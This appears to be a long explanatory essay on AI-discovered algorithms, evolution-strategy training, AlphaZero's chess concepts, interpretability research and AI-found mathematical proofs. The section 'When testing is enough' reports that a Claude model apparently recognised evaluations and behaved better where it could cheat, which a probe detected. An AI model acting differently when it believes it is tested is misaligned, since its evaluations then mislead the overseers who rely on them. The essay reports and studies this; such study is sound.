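Several open systems now offer what only Google had in early 2025. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *MadEvolve* (2026) applies the method to algorithms used in cosmology. Google began selling AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, 2026).

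Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists results from the system's first year. A change to the Spanner database cut the extra data it writes to storage by 20%. FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4% over an already optimised plan, which saves more than 15,000 km a year. AlphaEvolve also helped cut errors to a tenth of their previous level in quantum circuits for simulating molecules on Google's Willow processor.

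More recent systems give language models more freedom. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, used teams of AI agents to improve quantum algorithms. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) describes how the teams worked. The agents could not test their circuits, because today's quantum computers are too small to run them and ordinary computers cannot simulate them. Each idea therefore needed a proof in Lean before it could enter a shared notebook. Agents from different teams met every four hours to compare proposals. The notebook resembled AlphaEvolve's database, except that its entries needed a proof instead of a test run.

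The agents cut the resources needed by a circuit for studying nuclear fusion by a factor of 11.8, and made a common routine for calculating arcsines 290 times faster. A Lean proof rules out an algorithm that appears to work only because it passes a few test cases. But the proof can still be of the wrong statement if the specification has a gap, like the one in the sorting tests.

### How much the code explains

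The rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres is short enough to study in full. When a job arrives, a program called Borg finds the machines that have room for it, and the rule helps to choose among them. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule prefers the machine with the highest value of

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

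Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 GB of memory.

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 5 | 80 GB | 0.8 | 0.1 | −9.0 |
| C | 40 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Machine B scores worst because the job would leave it with one processor and 72 GB of memory that few other jobs could use. Half of the formula, m/c + c/m, is smallest when c and m are equal and grows quickly as they move apart. This half has a clear rationale, because it keeps a machine's free processors and memory in proportion.

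The other half, c + m, favours machines with plenty of room, so C beats A. A reader cannot tell from the formula why it favours these machines, since packing jobs tightly would also seem sensible. The reason is presumably the mix of jobs at Google, on which AlphaEvolve tested the rule. The formula also does not show why all four terms have equal weight.

Novikov and colleagues preferred this rule to a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and install. If a job ends up on an unexpected machine, an engineer can put the numbers into the formula and find out why. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already approved, so even a bad score cannot send a job to a machine without room for it. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the total computing capacity of Google's data centres, capacity that would otherwise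 have been unusable.

Other short programs are much less clear. FunSearch evolved rules for bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. The standard "best fit" rule puts each item into the fullest bin that has room. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) analysed the evolved rules in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*.

The researchers could explain one rule for bins of size 150 and items of size 20 to 100. It places an item only where the space left over would be at most 7 or more than 21. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when one bin has 75 free and another has 100. Best fit would put it in the first bin, leaving a gap of 15, which is too small for any item. The evolved rule puts it in the second, leaving 40. The rule uses about 2% fewer bins than best fit on average, but it does worse than best fit with fewer than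 90 items, probably because too few arrive to fill the gaps it leaves. Ten lines of the program never affect its choices.

A second rule has only a few lines, but one of them subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it. Herrmann and Pallez could not work out the effect from the code, so they ran experiments, as they would have for a neural network. In practice, the rule usually opens a new bin unless an item fits exactly or would leave a gap of more than about 20, a threshold that appears nowhere in the program.

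Romera-Paredes and colleagues claimed that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable. They also correctly described the general strategy, which is to use the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight. Herrmann and Pallez accept that description but set a stricter standard, that a reader should be able to predict from the code that a rule will beat best fit. Only the first evolved rule came close to meeting it. Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable thresholds, which used 0.71% fewer bins than the first evolved rule and 0.12% fewer than the second. They concede that knowing best fit could be beaten may have helped them. They also report that many evolved rules did poorly on items with other sizes in the wider tests of *Beyond the Hype* (2025).

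The names and comments that a language model writes can also mislead. In another evolved packing rule that Herrmann and Pallez reprint, a comment describes one line as penalising large bins. The line adds 0.8 to the scores of bins with a lot of room and 0.3 to the others, so it favours the bins with more room. In Google's scheduling program, c and m are called "residuals", which normally means what is left over, but they measure what the job would use. The evaluator runs the code without checking the names and comments, so selection does not correct them.

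For many mathematical problems, the evolved program searches for the solution. The program that found the 48-multiplication method shows how the search avoided poor solutions, but not why 48 products are enough. Georgiev and colleagues found their evolved search programs hard to interpret, and the best result often came from a series of programs, each improving on the previous result. The final constructions were more informative, and one of them, for a problem related to Kakeya sets, inspired a separate paper by Tao.

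For the next TPUs, AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called "counterintuitive". Google DeepMind's 2026 report does not describe the circuit, so outsiders cannot tell whether its mechanism is hard to explain or the engineers just had not expected it.

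## What grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero

The language models that write new programs for AlphaEvolve were trained mainly by gradient descent, as nearly all large neural networks are, and not by an evolutionary algorithm. The results of gradient descent also come without explanations, so researchers have to study a network after training to find out what it has learned. One group extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game, and tested whether four grandmasters could learn them.

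### Following a slope or comparing variants

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters. In gradient descent, a procedure called backpropagation computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error on some examples (the slope), and the program adjusts all the parameters to reduce the error. An evolutionary algorithm would instead score several altered copies of the network and favour the better ones. Backpropagation gets the slope for every parameter from one pass back through the network, but an evolutionary algorithm also works when the calculations have no slopes, because it needs only the scores.

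Neither method records what a parameter is for. If a training step raises a parameter from 0.31 to 0.32, a log can show which examples caused the change, but not what the parameter does in the finished network. The ancestry of an evolved string has the same limitation. A parameter with no effect on the error has a slope of zero, so it keeps its random starting value unless the training also shrinks unused parameters. There is no design reason for that value, just as there is none for a hitchhiking zero on the royal road.

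Some evolutionary methods also estimate the slope that backpropagation computes. Evolution strategies for neural networks usually use this formula:

slope ≈ (1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε) · ε]

θ is the list of parameters, and F is the score, where higher is better. The list ε is as long as θ and contains random draws from a standard bell curve, σ sets the size of the changes, and E means the average over many draws. Each random change therefore moves θ in its own direction, in proportion to the altered network's score.

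A network with one parameter, θ, and the score F(θ) = −(θ − 3)² scores highest at θ = 3. At θ = 1, the true slope is 4. If σ is 0.1, and ε = 1 and ε = −1 replace the random draws, the altered networks score −3.61 and −4.41. Multiplying each score by its ε gives −3.61 and 4.41. Their average is 0.4, and dividing that by σ gives 4.

The formula also works when the score has no useful slope. If a network scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a tiny change to a parameter usually leaves the score the same. Larger random changes sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the average shows which direction does so more often. The formula gives the slope of a smoothed score, which is the average score of networks scattered randomly around θ. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, proved that for many kinds of score this slope approaches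 the ordinary one in large networks, provided σ shrinks fast enough as the number of parameters grows. Under those conditions, the two methods take nearly the same path.

### Language models trained with evolution strategies

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) first applied this approach to deep neural networks, which learned to play games and control simulated bodies. Later networks had at most a few million parameters, and many researchers assumed that random changes would be hopelessly inefficient in networks with billions.

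Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models, that is, to train finished models further for a particular task. The models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the method changed all of them. The task was Countdown, in which a model has to reach a target using given numbers. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each step used only 30 altered copies of the model. To save memory, the program stored the seed of the random number generator for each copy and regenerated the changes when it needed them.

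| Model | Correct before training | Best result with reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| LLaMA, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| LLaMA, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies also outperformed reinforcement learning on the three other models. The researchers tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run but used the same settings for every evolutionary run, so tuning did not favour evolution. Still, Countdown is a single narrow task. When Qiu and colleagues trained models to answer concisely, evolution strategies exploited the score less than reinforcement learning did. They think this is because the method rewards many networks with slightly different parameters, and a trick that depends on exact values fails in most of them. The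 random soldering errors in the ST5 score worked in a similar way.

Training a language model from scratch seems to need far more copies. Sarkar and colleagues used up to 1,048,576 at each step, which would normally be far too slow. To speed it up, they built each random change to a table of parameters from two thin tables. For a 4,096 × 4,096 table, the thinnest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. With billion-parameter models and large populations, this made training about a hundred times as fast as ordinary evolution strategies. Their language model, which calculated only with small whole numbers, reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation. But the two models had different designs, so the gap does not show that the evolutionary method was better.

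A more specific reason to use evolution is that it can optimise scores that backpropagation cannot handle. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) asks a model a question and, separately, whether it knows the answer. The score depends on how the two replies relate, and standard backpropagation can't compute a gradient across two separate inputs. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares the two kinds of training by whether a model solves a mathematical problem at least once in several attempts.

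Whichever method sets a network's parameters, the result is a list of up to billions of numbers, so switching methods does not make the network easier to understand.

### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, built by DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position and estimates who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to choose which continuations to examine. Researchers can record the network's intermediate results, called activations, for any position.

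*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, looked for human concepts in these activations. According to The Decoder's *alphazero learns human concepts*, the team took positions from about 100,000 human games and computed the values of familiar concepts, such as king safety and material advantage, for each one. They then fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, to predict those values. The probes could predict many of the concepts. The network learned the values of the pieces first, then learned much of its basic opening knowledge in a short period and refined that knowledge over the rest of its training.

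This kind of probe needs a list of correct values for the concept, so it can detect only ideas that people have already defined. McGrath and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether researchers could learn something new from AlphaZero.

### Extracting ideas that had no name

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find out what grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero. They represented each concept as a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer of the network. The final version was published as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

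To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rated lower. They looked for a list with few non-zero weights that satisfied

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ holds the activations on the preferred line, z⁻ holds those on the other line, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose a layer has three activations. In one comparison they are (3, 1, 2) on the preferred line and (1, 1, 4) on the other, and in a second they are (2, 5, 1) and (3, 5, 4). The weights (1, 0, 0) satisfy the first condition but not the second. The weights (0, 0, −1) satisfy both, so they would represent a plan that keeps the third activation low. One of the two layers that the researchers searched had 16,384 activations.

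The researchers wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, since these were more likely to be advanced. So they used positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. By the standard rating formula, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one.

They then filtered the concepts for teachability. For each concept, they chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the example positions. They trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on others. It learned more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it soon reached a level that had taken the original program 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

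For the novelty filter, the researchers put positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games always reproduced its weights more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters. A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of the human games in the sample, but some player may still have thought of it before.

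### The test with four grandmasters

The study identifies the four players only by number, but Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

Each player worked on three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

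| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

Together, the players solved 13 puzzles before instruction and 24 afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The 2025 version gives the last player's score after instruction as 7 of 15, but its stated gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16, as do the percentages in the 2023 preprint.

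Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts once, eight rises, three ties and two falls averaging 0.85 imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that, so chance alone is not a very likely explanation.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. All four players received the instruction, so the study can't show how they would have done on the second set without it. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two sets at random, but there were only four per concept, so one set could easily have been harder. The players may also have simply learned to look for odd moves, though Schut and colleagues think this is less likely because players of this standard routinely do so anyway. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say a larger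 one is needed for statistical conclusions.

### What the players learned

In one puzzle, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. This seemingly wasted move weakened the position of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. As a result, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later and stand better. White would have been losing after the same sacrifice if the pawn had not been on h6.

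Another puzzle for the same concept included an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. A grandmaster called the plan useful but "not natural". The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

A player can check the reason for the bishop's detour by following the moves, but the idea that the two puzzles share is harder to describe. Schut and colleagues describe it as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, though they acknowledge that this may be incomplete. They also compared the concept's weights with those of known ideas and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links roughly indicate what the concept is about, but not how to recognise a position where it applies.

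The grandmasters therefore seem to have learned partly from examples, without anyone stating a rule. Chess teachers often use themed puzzles this way. The method suits experts who can recognise a pattern from a few positions and calculate the consequences, but it may not work in a field where nobody can quickly check an example.

### Why unreadable networks worry people

Understanding a network matters more when it is used for more than playing a game. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for urgent work on interpreting networks. He holds that nobody can stop the progress of AI but that people can still steer it.

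Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* how a lack of understanding limits that steering. Developers change a model's training and observe the result without knowing why the change worked or failed. If they could read the network, they might be able to find the cause of a strange behaviour, weaken the parts that produce deception, and detect when those parts become active while people use the model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that researchers fear catastrophic failures will become more likely if models grow more capable without becoming easier to interpret.

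Opinions differ on how much of a network people will ever understand. Chris Olah of Anthropic, a pioneer of interpretability research, has said that much of it may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

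### What interpretability researchers can read in 2026

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network's parts produce its behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes researchers' early success, in 2023, in matching combinations of neurons, the network's basic units, to concepts, and the problems that followed. In 2024 and 2025, different teams produced different maps of the same model's concepts, and many of the concepts proved vaguer than they had looked. A combination labelled "God", for instance, might respond to any awe-inspiring text. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

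Linear probes are one of those simpler methods, and researchers still use them widely. A probe can indicate that a model is processing something related to cats, but not how it answers a hard question about a sick cat. It may also miss contexts that its makers did not include. Developers can't safely use a probe as a penalty in training, because if the concept helps the model score well, training may move it to activations that the probe does not measure.

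Anthropic reported a more encouraging result in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small set of activation patterns in Claude, each linked to a word. A pattern can be active without Claude producing that word, so it may reveal a topic that the answer leaves out. Claude can report on these patterns and use them in reasoning, but much more of its processing is automatic and happens outside them, so reading them gives only part of the explanation.

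In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are also much easier to read than most researchers believe. One neuron in an old image-recognition network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which he and others had taken as evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together. He now thinks it detects a V shape, which both have. Other neurons seem to acquire extra meanings gradually. One in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

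A "neuron pole" is one direction, positive or negative, in which a neuron can respond. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times reports that he found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, whereas his 2023 project had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

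These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak responses the auditor includes. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that a technical paper was still to come. It also reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought several of the examples still had more than one meaning.

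Nanda's other objection would hold even if every label were right, because a neuron that detects pointed objects could play a quite different role when another neuron is also active. Thompson had the same difficulty on a tiny scale. He knew which cells of his circuit mattered long before he could explain what most of them did together. Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are less contradictory than they look, because Cammarata's figure is about what single neurons respond to, while Hilton's is about how the whole network works, for which there is no agreed measure.

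Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it goes on, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. If he is right, explaining a whole network could be easier than explaining only the parts that matter for safety. This is the most speculative part of his essay.

### When testing is enough

Many users don't need to understand how a network works. Someone who wants a good chess move can trust AlphaZero because of its results, and the worst a bad move can do is lose a game. Ball notes that people used steam engines long before they understood them, and that trying to explain the engines led to thermodynamics. Insisting on an explanation first would have delayed both the engines and the science.

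Testing works best when the tests resemble actual use and somebody can recognise a bad result before it does much harm. But a language model that answers millions of different requests will encounter many situations nobody tested.

Tests are also less informative if a model can recognise them, as Ofria's digital organisms in effect did. Anthropic suspected that a Claude Mythos model was recognising tests when it did unusually well in situations that offered it a chance to cheat. Its researchers built a linear probe for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test, and found them 8–17% of the time. Reading one direction in the model's activations was enough to show, without explaining the whole network, that some of the good results might not carry over to ordinary use.

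## Mathematical proofs found by AI in 2026

People can check a mathematical proof completely, whereas they can test a chess program or a chatbot only on examples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, AI systems and mathematicians had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than were resolved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the highest total for a single year was four. Computers have checked every step of many of the new proofs, including some that hardly anyone understands yet.

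### What a proof checker certifies

AlphaProof translated the proof about Kakeya sets into Lean, a language with a small core program that checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. Proofs in Lean usually build on Mathlib, a large library of theorems that Lean has already checked. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers passing such a check a much higher standard of certainty than journals normally demand.

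A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. If someone defines a prime as a whole number divisible only by 1 and itself, then 1 counts as prime, and Lean will check statements about these "primes" instead of the usual ones.

A checked proof may also give little idea of why the theorem holds. For example, n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n. One way to prove this is to check the six possible remainders when n is divided by 6. The remainders 0 to 5 give 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6. Another way is to write n³ − n as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), the product of three consecutive numbers. One of them must be a multiple of 3, and at least one must be even. Lean would accept both proofs, but only the second suggests a further theorem, that the product of four consecutive numbers is a multiple of 24.

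### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have argued about computer proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, which took a computer more than 1,000 hours to check.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, and nobody could survey Appel and Haken's. He argued that accepting their theorem meant relying partly on an experiment with a machine and changing the meaning of "proof". Georges Gonthier answered part of this objection in 2005 by completing a version of the whole proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. People who trust Coq's small core no longer need to trust Appel and Haken's programs. They still rely on a machine, but mathematicians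 also make mistakes when they survey long proofs by hand.

William Thurston, a Fields medalist, explained the unease differently in 1994. He thought that few people really doubted the theorem, but that they were dissatisfied because they wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. Thurston regarded such understanding as the aim of mathematics. Gonthier's work did not help people understand the proof. Four other mathematicians had reduced the number of arrangements to 633 in the 1990s, which is still far too many to check comfortably by hand.

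### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The textbook way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations. Better methods lower this exponent, and the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the greatest lower bound of all τ for which some method needs at most a constant times n^τ operations. If a method multiplies v × v matrices of blocks using r products, applying it recursively to the blocks gives an exponent of log r / log v. Strassen's method, with v = 2 and r = 7, gives about 2.807, and AlphaEvolve's 48 products for 4 × 4 matrices give about 2.79.

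| Method or bound | Exponent | Growth in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 7 times |
| Best bound before OpenAI's work | 2.371 | 5.17 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 times |
| Lowest conceivable value | 2 | 4 times |

The exponent of matrix multiplication cannot be less than 2 because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes researchers' hopes of reaching exactly 2.

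On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of results from an internal AI model, including a proof that ω is at most 9/4. The previous records came from decades of refining one approach. OpenAI's proof starts instead from polynomial multiplication. It uses an abstract theory of Strassen's to show that methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist, but does not construct them.

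Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, published an explicit construction on October 30. It begins with a trick for multiplying one polynomial, A, by several others. Suppose there are four others, P₁ to P₄. Pass combines them into three:

E₁ = P₁ − zP₂, E₂ = P₂ − zP₃, E₃ = P₃ − zP₄

The next step is to multiply each of these by A, shift the results and add them up:

AE₁ + z·AE₂ + z²·AE₃ = AP₁ − z³·AP₄

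The middle terms cancel. If A and the four others have two coefficients each, AP₁ goes up to z² and the other term starts at z³, so the first three coefficients of the sum are those of AP₁. Comparing AP₁ with AE₁ then gives AP₂, and the remaining products follow in the same way, so three multiplications produce four products.

This does not save any work yet, because the E's are longer than the P's. With more polynomials, however, a gap opens between the two remaining terms, and Pass fits part of one further product into it. In total, c multiplications then give c + 1 whole products and part of another. By repeating the trick in many variables, Pass reaches any exponent above

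(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The 2/c term comes from the two extra outputs, and the 3/(c − 1) term comes from the longer polynomials. With c = 10, the formula gives 2.367, slightly better than the record before OpenAI's work. With c = 100, it gives 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the expression approaches 9/4. Pass's proof therefore shows where the 9/4 comes from. The method has no practical use because its constant factors are enormous.

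Other researchers simplified the proof in different ways. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, removed some of the abstract theory and extended the result from complex numbers to every field, that is, every number system with the four basic operations. In *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026), the last step takes only a few lines. It starts from the inequality

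p^(4/3) ≤ (2p − 1)^(3/ω)

which holds for every whole number p from 1 upwards. As p grows, this can stay true only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, so ω ≤ 9/4. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proves that the ingredients of this approach cannot give a better bound, however one combines them.

### Why no method can do better

On November 24, OpenAI published a proof that no method of any kind can beat 9/4, so ω is exactly 9/4. The Russian technology site iXBT explains the result in *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). Any arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million, or five for every entry in the answer. The paper allows division, but the Lean version covers only circuits without it. This difference matters less than it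 seems, because Strassen proved in 1973 that division does not reduce the number of multiplications for problems of this kind, at least over infinite fields.

Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* outlines the argument, which concerns an apparently unrelated task, checking lists for repeated items. One network can check a list by sorting it and comparing neighbours. If ω were below 9/4, many such networks could be compressed into one too small to do the job. Aaronson was surprised less by the value 9/4 than by the fact that anyone could prove a value above 2.

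### Spanning trees in linear time

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose the possible links between four towns cost 1 for A–B, 2 for B–C, 3 for A–C, 4 for C–D and 5 for B–D. A simple method goes through the links from cheapest to most expensive and skips any that would close a loop. It takes A–B and B–C, skips A–C, and takes C–D, for a total of 7. It is easy to see why this works, since removing the most expensive link from any loop leaves everything connected.

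Sorting a network's links takes longer than reading them, so researchers looked for an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the network's size. They found one that uses random choices. Without random choices, the best proven time was larger by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which is at most 4 for any network that could exist in practice. Whether the random choices were necessary was therefore a theoretical question, but it stayed open for decades.

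In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that they proved was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, although nobody could work out how fast that was. They could prove it was optimal because the algorithm first searches for the best procedure for very small networks, then uses that procedure on pieces of a large network.

On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that runs in linear time without making random choices. If it works only by comparing costs, as the earlier algorithms do, then Pettie and Ramachandran's earlier algorithm also runs in linear time.

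According to the three researchers' account, which Aaronson quotes, OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas in the proof "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it before anyone else had to read it. They do not say how much they changed, so it is hard to judge how readable the model's own version was.

### A disproof in geometry

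*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) describes another result from the same week. A polyhedron's diameter is the largest number of edges one may need to walk along to get from one corner to another. Warren Hirsch suggested in 1957 that the diameter is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and its diameter is 3, equal to this limit. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%. Researchers then asked whether the limit could be some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions, and OpenAI's model proved that it could not.

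This matters for the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems by moving from corner to corner of such a shape. On some shapes, even the shortest route between two corners is extremely long.

Experts had disagreed about whether the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was true. Huiberts wrote that a solution by AI had felt inevitable but still marked the end of an era. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, notes that many recent AI results answer questions he had posed or studied. He had led an online collaboration on this conjecture. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so they are not a speciality of AI.

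### How the systems search

The companies have disclosed little about how their models found these proofs. OpenAI attributes its papers to an unreleased internal model. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has not revealed the computing time, the instructions or how much people steered the work on the Hirsch disproof. Khanna and his colleagues named their model and its effort settings. None of these accounts mentions a population of candidates, crossover or selection, so there is no basis for calling the searches evolutionary.

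OpenAI has also not explained how it selected the problems or how often the model failed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton argued that a serious scientific discussion of the system needs this information. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how likely the model is to solve a new problem.

### Reading the proofs

When OpenAI released the October collection of 372 results, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Aaronson quotes her first impressions of the paper, which she found so badly written that she could not read it without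 AI help. She said that its citations were often irrelevant and that it relied on a bizarre new code built by a complicated recursion. Astra had to combine claims from all over the paper when she asked it for the main properties of one component. She still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code.

Bad writing and new ideas both make the papers hard to understand. An editor or another AI model could reorder the claims and correct the citations, but readers would still have to learn how the new code works. Wilton thought the papers varied wildly in quality and expected that checking and digesting them all would take months.

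Lean helps with only part of this work. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) relays OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean version could have errors. *From solving to 'digesting'*, a mathematician's commentary published by CNA, reports that OpenAI has since retracted some papers because of mistakes. When Lean has fully checked a result, readers can concentrate on the ideas instead of looking for errors.

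Even the person who posed a problem may have to rely on a check of the proof without fully understanding it. David Turturian, a recent graduate, used Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to prove a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made 18 years earlier. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson considers the proof correct but does not fully understand it. Before publication, Turturian's company showed the proof to leading specialists, who could explain the result.

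### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The longest of these proofs is of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, released it on November 20 as about 17 million lines of Lean. Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared full confidence in it the next day. Reading the proof full time, at one line every ten seconds, would take about 24 years.

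Anthropic then used Claude to reduce the proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. The same reader would now need a little over five weeks to read it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that Alpöge himself had said the original code was full of garbage. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, regardless of its length, so useless steps can survive in it much as they do in evolved formulas.

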